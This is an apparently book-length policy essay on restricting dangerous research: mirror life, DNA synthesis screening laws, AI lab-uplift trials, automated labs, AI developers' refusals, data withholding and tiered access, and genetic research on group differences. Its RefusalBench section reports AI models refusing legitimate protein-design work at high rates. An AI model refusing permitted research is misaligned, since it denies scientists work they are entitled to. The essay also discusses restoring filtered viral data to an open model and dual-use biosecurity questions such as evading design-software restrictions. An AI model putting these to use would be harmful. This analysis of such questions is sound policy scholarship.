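Some people want to restrict the AI tools themselves. *Mirror Life Threats*, from the American security organisation NTI, suggests screening customers who seek AI software for designing enzymes, as well as those who order specialised chemicals. In October 2026 *The Economist* called for limits on the use of AI in work leading directly to mirror organisms, according to MK.ru's *Учёные приблизились к созданию очень опасных искусственных организмов* (2026). Restrictions on the software could be evaded, because a mirror enzyme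 should act on mirror molecules exactly as the ordinary enzyme acts on ordinary ones. A user could design an ordinary enzyme, which would look innocent, and then build its mirror image. An order for large amounts of mirror building blocks would be much more revealing.

### Whether to study the danger

Some research on the risk is safe enough to encourage. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Fady now wants laboratory tests of whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, using experiments that would not help anyone make them. Adamala and colleagues also support research on immunity and detection, provided it is open and international and produces neither mirror bacteria nor their key precursors. Forbidding these studies would leave the ban based on a guess and give its critics no fair way to overturn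 it.

Other questions about the risk are closer to weapon design. Esvelt thinks the main remaining uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would do the most harm, including what genes it would carry, what it would eat and how it would escape immune defences. Someone planning an attack would need the same answers. The U.S. government policy generally lets scientists study these questions by computer, and an AI agent could make such studies much cheaper.

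The 2024 warning created an attention hazard because it publicized a dangerous kind of organism and discussed how someone might make it. Publishing it was still reasonable, since scientists could not check a secret argument and governments could not agree to ban something they had never heard of. Those reasons do not justify publishing a ranking of the most destructive designs. An AI agent could reasonably help test whether immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but it should not recommend which bacterium to build in mirror form.

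## DNA synthesis screening and the laboratory as the point of enforcement

The US funding policy of July 2026 generally restricts work on a dangerous organism, such as a mirror bacterium, only when someone proposes to build it. Many biosecurity specialists want governments to concentrate their controls at that stage. They now also argue that if AI systems make hypotheses and designs very easy to produce, experiments become the scarce part of research, and that laboratories and their suppliers are easier to watch than everyone who can use a chatbot.

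### Where research gets stuck

Some scientists already say that experiments are holding them up. Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 637 scientists for a report released in September 2026. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI, and even in that group fewer than half reported the shift.

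More than half of 300 industry leaders surveyed by the Pistoia Alliance, a life science industry group, saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, but only 1% saw it doing so in the "wet lab", where people handle chemicals and living material (R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*). *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several discoveries made with teams of AI agents, including antibody fragments that bind to the COVID-19 virus. In every case, people had carried out the physical experiments.

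### What makes a good point of enforcement

Besides being scarce, a good point of enforcement must be necessary, so that nobody can get the dangerous result without it. It must also be visible to someone other than the investigator, for example because it involves an order, a delivery or a building. Good ideas were scarce for most of history, but nobody could inspect them. Only a few suppliers should control the step, since any one of them can undermine the rest. And it must be hard to replace, or people a supplier turns away will find a substitute or make their own.

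The material for a nuclear bomb meets all these conditions, so Judge Warren could be confident that nobody would build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. The computing needed to break a cipher meets almost none of them, because computing has many other uses and a supplier can't easily tell one job from another.

Each additional supplier, like each additional investigator, is another chance for a ban to fail. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of filling a particular dangerous order, the chance that at least one would fill it is 33% with 40 suppliers and 98% with 400.

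Controls on laboratories also fit well with the case for free inquiry, because people can still ask questions, do calculations and publish. But like any control applied late in the research process, they have to work for as long as a dangerous design exists, and in every country where someone could use it.

### How companies screen orders

Biologists can order DNA online by specifying the sequence, and a company makes and ships it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could also do harm. Private companies then took the first steps towards preventing misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their orders. It had 40 members in 10 countries in 2025,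 according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), a presentation from the manufacturer Twist Bioscience.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows both what someone wants and who wants it. DNA synthesis companies therefore compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as the head of one such company explains (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). US government guidance also recommends verifying whoever receives a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*). Screening has known gaps, which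 companies and officials are trying to close.

Screening relies less on the investigator's honesty than the funding rules for gain-of-function research do. Those rules start with a scientist's own statement about whether a project is dangerous, but a synthesis company can check the sequence itself. The company still has to rely partly on the customer's account of what the sequence is for.

Synthetic DNA is visible, and a fairly small number of companies supply much of it. It meets the other two conditions less well. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese press report). Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on the spot, so they don't need to order every sequence.

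Competition also weakens voluntary screening. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system", in which responsible companies pay for checks, delay some orders and refuse others, and may lose business to a competitor that skips screening. Companies like his therefore want the government to regulate them. They would benefit if the law imposed the same costs on their competitors, but so would the public, since one careless supplier can undo the screening done by all the others.

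### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, leaders in AI, biotechnology and national security published an open letter asking American legislators to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. The letter had 69 signatories, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB (2026)). They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter. FAI's statement on the letter (2026) adds that leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it.

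*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which GEN published in full in 2026, asked Congress to pass a screening law that session. The law would require DNA suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines to check requests for sequences of concern and verify customers before shipping. Suppliers would also have to record orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. The signatories argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it. They also asked states to consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws.

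Christine Wormuth, one of the signatories, described obtaining synthetic DNA as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". The letter said that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but conceded that the evidence about the threats AI now poses was "genuinely mixed". It also argued that screening would be worthwhile whatever one thought of AI, because scientists had recognised the danger it addresses for decades.

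The heads of AI companies were asking Congress to regulate a product that other companies sell. Screening would let their systems keep answering biology questions while DNA suppliers did much of the work of preventing misuse. That doesn't make screening a bad idea, and the suppliers who signed were volunteering to bear the cost, but it is a reason to ask what the AI companies should do as well.

### What the law requires

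The United States has made screening a condition of federal funding, but not yet a general requirement. An April 2024 framework required scientists with federal life science funding to buy from suppliers that screened. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

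NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life science funding, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
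- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy requires a benchtop DNA synthesiser to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, although it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This enforces screening inside the laboratory, where a supplier could not otherwise see what the machine was making. According to 王, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for machines already in use.

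Researchers who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the July policy, including up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening. But he doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

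For a private laboratory, company or individual without federal money, screening remains voluntary. Under the policy, agencies should encourage suppliers to screen every order but cannot require it. A supplier that serves customers both with and without federal money may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt hopes, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to do so.

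Two bills would close this gap. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). It would cover every supplier selling to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). In mid-November NTI was asking the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, so the signatories of the June letter were unlikely to get the law they wanted that session. California legislators had proposed similar state requirements.

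Other governments have mostly relied on guidance. The United Kingdom published screening guidance in 2024 that sets out good practice but is not legally binding. Peresson (2025), in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, also lists a New Zealand gene technology bill and an international standard for gene synthesis with a section on biosecurity. According to Diggans, the European Union was drafting a Biotech Act in 2025 and considering whether the act should require screening. Such legislation usually takes more than a year to pass and longer to take effect.

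Van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*, explains that governments have been slow because biological weapons have not worked well on the battlefield, so states have had little interest in regulating the technologies behind them, which private companies mostly control. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American law might still lead foreign companies to adopt screening without waiting for a treaty, because they want to keep access to the American market. This incentive would be stronger for a company with many American customers than for one that sells only at home.

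#### How much coverage is enough

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its staff also want rules and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Screening by 80% of suppliers does little good if buyers know which suppliers don't screen.

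If refusals had no consequences, even a buyer who tried up to five suppliers at random would have a 67% chance of finding one that doesn't screen. Raising screening coverage to 95% would reduce that chance to 23%. Reporting refused orders to the authorities is therefore about as important as refusing them, since a report can prompt an investigation.

This secrecy is in tension with Heather Douglas's view that a ban on research should be precise and known to everyone. The government could publish the general rule and the process for checking customers but keep its test results confidential. Legitimate customers would then know what to expect, but outsiders would have to take the government's word that the system worked.

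### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

Screening is less important if people who obtain dangerous material don't know how to use it. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI could teach people the necessary skills. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted hands-on tasks modelled on producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

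The AI group did no better overall. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut their chances by about a quarter, or more than doubled them.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, making their completion rate about twice the internet group's, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

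The trial also doesn't show how useful those models would have been to someone with training. The organisers provided the DNA, so the trial measured skill but not the ability to obtain DNA, which is the step that screening controls. Still, nine people with little experience completed the core sequence in eight weeks, which suggests that skill is a serious obstacle for novices but not one a government should rely on alone.

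A later analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND suggests that bad advice explained some of the failures. For one task, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting laboratory work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, conclude that the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. That may be too high for novices in general, since the people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work.

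Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They therefore think a new trial might find a larger benefit. The old result probably understates how much current models can help a novice, but nobody can calculate by how much from the models' answers alone, because a novice might still contaminate samples after receiving perfect advice. Someone would have to repeat the trial with new participants.

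### Laboratories without laboratory workers

Customers can have experiments run in an automated laboratory without much skill of their own. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, launched its Cloud Lab in March 2026. Scientists describe an experiment in plain language, and an AI agent immediately quotes a price for running it on the company's automated equipment, according to R&D World. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments.

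Remote laboratories could make dangerous work easier to do, but also easier to stop, because customers depend on the operator's equipment instead of their own. A DNA supplier sees only the sequence and has to infer its purpose. The operator of a remote laboratory sees the whole procedure and knows who is paying for it, so it would have better evidence for refusing a suspicious experiment. It could also require human approval when an AI agent submits the request.

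However, the operator has to check the experiments it is asked to run. The November policy governs how federally funded laboratories buy DNA and synthesizers, but not which experiments a remote laboratory should refuse. NTI warns that such laboratories can accelerate experiments at a scale and speed that existing safeguards were not designed for. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues likewise think current policy does not address the combination of capable AI models and remotely accessible laboratories, and want screening and accountability at the point where digital designs become physical experiments.

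A company that owns both the AI system and the robots is harder to supervise, because no separate operator can refuse its experiments. Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars to build robotic "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs raised $300 million for automated materials research. Outside suppliers could still refuse to sell such a company DNA, but they would not see what it did with ordinary materials. Regulators could inspect the company's buildings, as Cambridge could inspect laboratories in the 1970s, if the law allowed it and the inspectors understood the software.

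For now, automated laboratories can do only a narrow range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an AI agent had made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. Experiments are therefore likely to stay scarce for some time. But investors are spending heavily to end that scarcity, and each success will give suppliers and operators more requests to check.

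### Questions that need no laboratory

Laboratory controls cannot stop research that needs no laboratory. Attacking the HAWK signature scheme required no DNA orders or laboratory robots, and neither did producing OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts. In biology, too, an AI system can use the enormous amounts of data already collected to answer questions that the original researchers never asked, for example by reanalysing genetic data to compare groups of people. Anyone who wants to stop such an analysis has to restrict the data, the computation or the publication.

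People also object to some research because of its findings. DNA synthesis screening can prevent someone from making a virus, but it can't stop a study from exposing a private fact or insulting a group. Even for dangerous biology, the design remains an information hazard because someone could use it at a company or in a country with weaker controls.

Preventing the design as well would require restricting the AI system that produces it, which some developers have tried to do by leaving dangerous biological data out of training. This is a much broader restriction than refusing a shipment of DNA, because it also affects people who want to understand a pathogen but never intend to make one.

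## AI developers' refusals and withheld training data

A developer can restrict what people investigate with its AI system by keeping some data out of training, so that the system never learns the subject well. It can train the system to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks them. It can also offer the same system with different safeguards to different users. Developers mostly choose these restrictions themselves, which makes a few companies and laboratories gatekeepers for everyone who does research with their systems.

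### Leaving data out of training

The best-known example of withheld data is Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, released with the chip company NVIDIA in February 2025. It learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from the training data to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons", Euronews (2026) reported. On some tasks involving those viruses, Evo 2 did no better than chance. When testers tried to make it produce viral proteins, the results were "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog.

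Developers who leave out training data don't have to judge anyone's intentions, but they also can't make exceptions for legitimate researchers. Leaving out data can also put the developer at a disadvantage. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the main option is to exclude large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI systems learn from enormous general collections.

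Evo 2's developers also released its parameters, code and training data openly, as Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* describes, and the viral genomes they left out were available elsewhere, so a user could put viral data back within a month. Researchers who did the same as a test found that the altered model was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how much of the lost ability this restored, because Evo 2 was never trained with the viral data from the start. In ordinary language models, leaving data out takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo than other safeguards do. It is not yet known whether this is also true of biological models.

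### A proposal to control new pathogen data

A developer that leaves dangerous data out of training achieves little if others can download the same data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The article had 12 authors and built on the Asilomar entreaty, which more than 100 researchers had endorsed. Newsmax confused the two groups when it reported that over 100 researchers were issuing the warning. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, said that developers currently have to make their "best guess" about which data are dangerous because there is no expert-backed guidance (Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026)).

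An overlapping group set out the details. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data into five levels according to what an AI model might learn from them:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of use |
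| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, persist or evade detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approved uses |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Users screened in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and only checked results could leave. Services such as OpenSAFELY in England already handle health records this way, though not for training large AI models. The rules would cover only newly created data but would bind every scientist, including those with private funding.

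Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They drew this lesson from the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

The most serious practical objection is that data access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic post by a University of Virginia author, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Vaccine makers were already using the data by then. The proposal allows governments to lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would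 have had to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. In a pandemic, hospitals and laboratories often upload sequences within 24 to 48 hours (Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*), so even a week's deliberation would be a long delay.

Restricting only new data makes this problem worse, because all data on a newly discovered virus are new. The board could leave such data open by default, which would protect the early response but also release some of the most sensitive data.

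The five levels are also based on the uncertain assumption that a model's abilities closely follow the kind of data it learned from, and in particular that it needs laboratory measurements to predict how dangerous a virus will be. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if models can generalise well from such data. The scheme also would not restrict data that has already been published, and it would work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

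### How often models refuse legitimate research

Refusals affect far more people than data controls would, because anyone who uses a chatbot can be refused. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurement of refusals in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks and made three versions of each, changing only the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen such as tuberculosis, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. In May 2026, they gave all 141 requests to 19 models five times each and used other AI models to classify the answers.

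| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Controlled pathogen or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

These are the shares of requests that six of the models refused or deflected. Across all 19 models, the refusal rate for ordinary human proteins was 20%, and several models refused none. The researchers work for a company and had encountered such refusals in their own work, but they published their prompts and code, so others can check the results. An earlier paper, *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025), also reported large differences between developers. In its test of 512 prompts, mostly about controlled substances, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%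 and a Mistral model refused none.

Refusals are more disruptive when an AI agent does the work, because one refusal can stop a whole series of steps. A model with a 20% chance of refusing each of five steps would finish only 33% of the time if the refusals were independent. At Grok's 3%, it would finish 86% of the time. Refusals within one project probably occur together, which would make the 33% figure too low.

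Refusing more requests did not always make a model safer. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins as Opus 4.6, which had already refused every request in the most dangerous category. Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting their refusal rate for human proteins from their refusal rate for controlled pathogens and toxins. Grok scored highest at 0.79, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.23.

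This score is a questionable measure of safety because it counts every refusal in the most dangerous category as correct, even though those requests also described legitimate research. One was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be the start of a treatment. The researchers therefore wrote 15 other requests whose stated aim was to make something more harmful. Seven models refused these every time, but three refused only one attempt in 75. So a strict developer can turn away many honest scientists without stopping someone with bad intentions, who can use a more permissive model.

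Models also help with requests they should refuse. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), eight models refused only 52% of a set of requests for help with scientific misconduct.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Tiered access is meant to let developers restrict a subject without turning away everyone who works on it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations. Fable 5 passed risky questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Users might get a worse answer instead of a refusal.

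Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes that give vetted people access to Mythos 5.1, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government, and for now only US organisations can use Mythos 5.1. Researchers without access could be at a real disadvantage. Anthropic reports that nearly half the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%.

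OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, also in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

Tiered access depends on knowing who is asking and why. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that between December and August Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic said intent was hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users can hide it, and concluded that developers must use account and institutional information to check that people are legitimate. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes criteria for these checks and bases access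 on how risky the tool is. A known university will pass such checks more easily than a new company, an amateur or a laboratory in a poor country.

### Whether developers should decide

Developers know their systems better than governments do and can correct mistakes faster. Anthropic says that harmless medical and elementary biology questions trigger its latest biology safeguards 85% less often than they triggered the ones launched with Fable 5, less than three months earlier. That figure does not cover professional research, which Fable 5.1 still passes to weaker models. Even so, the US government took more than ten months longer than planned just to write its gain-of-function policy. Developers can also see suspicious requests across many accounts, which a regulator or an ethics review board usually cannot.

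The weakness of these restrictions is that nobody outside the company has to agree to them. When the Cambridge council stopped research in 1976, it gave the scientists a hearing and explained its decision. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which suggests that the models gave standard messages rather than reasons specific to the request. A user can apply for wider access, but the company that imposed the restriction helps decide the application. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board, deadlines and appeals for pathogen data, and these would be just as useful here.

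Developers also have money at stake. Fable 5 diverted some requests related to biology, cybersecurity and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk because a copy could be released without adequate safeguards. That concern is fair, but preventing distillation also protects Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Commercial pressure can also loosen restrictions. Anthropic presented its reduction in false alarms as a response to feedback from customers, who notice when a safeguard blocks harmless work. People who might be killed by an engineered virus have no comparable way to complain that a safeguard is too weak.

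A public body could sensibly hear appeals and decide which kinds of request to restrict, while developers build and operate the safeguards. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation might take on some of the public body's role. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, replacing voluntary consultations. But the public body's power would need the same protections against political abuse as any other veto.

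### How long a refusal lasts

A developer can enforce a refusal only on its own service. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag also holds for a dangerous ability, and the developer of the open model doesn't restrict it, a closed model's refusal would delay access by about four months. The American rules on screening DNA orders, published in November 2026, take full effect 11 months later, so the delay would cover only about a third of those 11 months.

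The estimate concerns models' general abilities, and the delay could be longer for a specialised biological skill that depends on scarce data. Developers of open models can also leave out dangerous data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends evaluating a model before it becomes widely available, including what it might do after someone adds more biological data. Early evaluation matters because developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

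Controls on new data may last longer than refusals. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that producing biological data still takes money and expertise, while computing and programming have become widely accessible. They add that developers could release open models with less worry if outsiders could not get the data needed to make those models dangerous. A narrow restriction on data could then allow more research than many companies' broad refusals do.

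### The case for giving defenders access

If a restriction lasts only a few months, its value depends on what defenders do in that time. Vinod Vaikuntanathan's argument for letting people attack ciphers applies to other software. If a company's security staff can't use the best models, attackers may find a flaw first once an open model catches up. Restrictions also work best against people who obey them. In a threat assessment quoted by Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic linked significant dual-use research to state actors who "routinely evade our access controls".

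Fable 5.1's cyber rules are partly consistent with this argument. The public can use it to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. This restriction excludes some defensive work, because security teams often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will prioritize fixing it. Unless the user has special access, Anthropic sends requests for penetration testing (in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission) to weaker models.

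The argument for wide access is weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture first. Until defences against a new pathogen can spread nearly as fast as the pathogen, giving everyone the same biological tools would probably help attackers more than defenders. That is a good reason to restrict the most dangerous work on pathogens, but it doesn't justify refusing to help a scientist design a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein.

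## Genetic research on cognitive differences between groups

Critics of genetic research on whether some groups are innately more intelligent than others fear that people will believe the results, and that the belief alone will harm the groups ranked lowest. Controls on pathogens and ciphers, by contrast, are meant to stop people from using dangerous information. The genetic research requires no laboratory or rare material, so those who want to restrain it have had to rely on scientists' consciences and on the people who control journals, grants and access to data.

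### What current methods can show

Most research on the genetics of intelligence compares individuals within one population. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, researchers search the DNA of many people for variants that are slightly more common in those who, for example, stayed longer in school. Abdel Abdellaoui, a geneticist in Amsterdam who does this work, hopes it will help explain conditions such as autism and bipolar disorder. But Undark's *In Genetics, a Tense Coexistence of Mainstream and Fringe Views* reports that geneticists generally say their current tools cannot determine how much, if any, of an observed difference between groups comes from genes.

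Genetic differences within groups do not show what causes a difference between groups. The biologist Richard Lewontin imagined sowing the same mixture of seed in rich soil and in poor soil. Within each plot, the plants would differ in height only because of their genes, but the difference in average height between the plots would come entirely from the soil.

A GWAS finds correlations that may have nothing to do with biology. A study of chopstick use in San Francisco would find many associated variants simply because those variants are more common in people of East Asian descent. Researchers can correct for much of this within a fairly uniform population, but doing so between groups is much harder because ancestry is correlated with income, schooling, neighbourhood and how others treat a person.

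Small errors also add up when researchers combine the variants into a polygenic score, which gives each variant a weight and adds them together. The predicted gap between two groups is the sum, over all the variants, of 2 × (difference in frequency) × (weight). The 2 is there because people carry two copies of most genes. If 1,000 variants each differed in frequency by 10 percentage points, and social differences had biased each weight by 0.005 standard deviations in favour of the same group, the score would show a gap of a full standard deviation (1,000 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 1) even if the groups had identical genetic potential.

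Something similar happened with height, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Several studies concluded that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with more uniform data, and most of the evidence disappeared.

Comparing siblings removes many of these errors, because each child inherits a random mix of the parents' variants. But siblings have nearly the same ancestry, so these studies provide little evidence about differences between ancestry groups. Current methods therefore can neither establish nor rule out a genetic gap, and they can't determine how large it would be or which group it would favour. The evidence that environment matters is much stronger, since average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next in many countries during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genes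 to explain.

### Kitcher's argument for restraint

Philip Kitcher published an argument against pursuing such questions in 1997 and expanded it in a book in 2001. He imagines a society in which one group has worse lives than others, partly because most people once thought its members naturally inferior. Few people still say so in public, but many are inclined to believe it. Scientists then investigate whether this belief is true.

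Kitcher argues that the group being studied can expect to lose from this research. If the evidence seems to favour inferiority, the old belief in its inferiority will revive and governments will cut programmes that help it. If the evidence seems to favour equality, little will change. He also thinks the evidence will probably be indecisive, and that most people will regard inferiority as close to certain even though a careful judge would put its probability at about 50%.

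The following numbers are invented to show how the argument works. They measure how much better or worse off the disadvantaged group would be after each result.

| Result of the research | Chance | Effect if people read it fairly | Effect if people read it with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of equality | 10% | +5 | +5 |
| Indecisive evidence | 80% | 0 | −100 |
| Clear evidence of inferiority | 10% | −100 | −100 |
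| Expected effect | | −9.5 | −89.5 |

Almost nine-tenths of the expected harm comes from people misreading the evidence. With biased readers, the group would gain on average only if the chance of clear evidence for equality were above 95%. But if people read the evidence fairly, and clear evidence of equality helped the group as much as the opposite result hurt it, the expected effect would be zero. The strength of the argument therefore depends on its claims about the public.

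Kitcher supports the claim of bias with historical evidence. Since the nineteenth-century skull measurers, scientists have repeatedly claimed to find a biological basis for inequality, and people have widely accepted these claims until others painstakingly exposed the flaws. He has less evidence for the political effects, and concedes that showing them would take detailed sociological work. His argument counts only the effects on the disadvantaged group, because he thinks we should not pursue research likely to make those people even worse off.

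Defenders of the research often compare themselves to Galileo. Kitcher replies that Galileo contradicted what nearly everyone in his society believed, so people were biased against his conclusions. Someone who claims to have found racial differences in intelligence contradicts most academics but tells many other people what they already suspect.

#### Why he rejects a ban

Kitcher thinks scientists should refrain from research that meets his conditions, but he opposes forbidding it because a ban would suggest that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth. A child who asked why nobody may study racial differences would probably hear that everyone knows what the research would find. Withdrawing public money might have the same effect, because the researchers could present themselves as victims of censorship. He even wonders whether publishing his own argument might do harm.

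That leaves the decision to individual scientists, and Kitcher doubts that they will restrain themselves, because people attracted to the subject will tend to deny that past research was biased or believe that new methods have solved the problem. This resembles the unilateralist's curse. If everyone convinced by his argument leaves the field, the researchers who remain will be those least worried about misreading the evidence, and there will be fewer competent critics to correct them.

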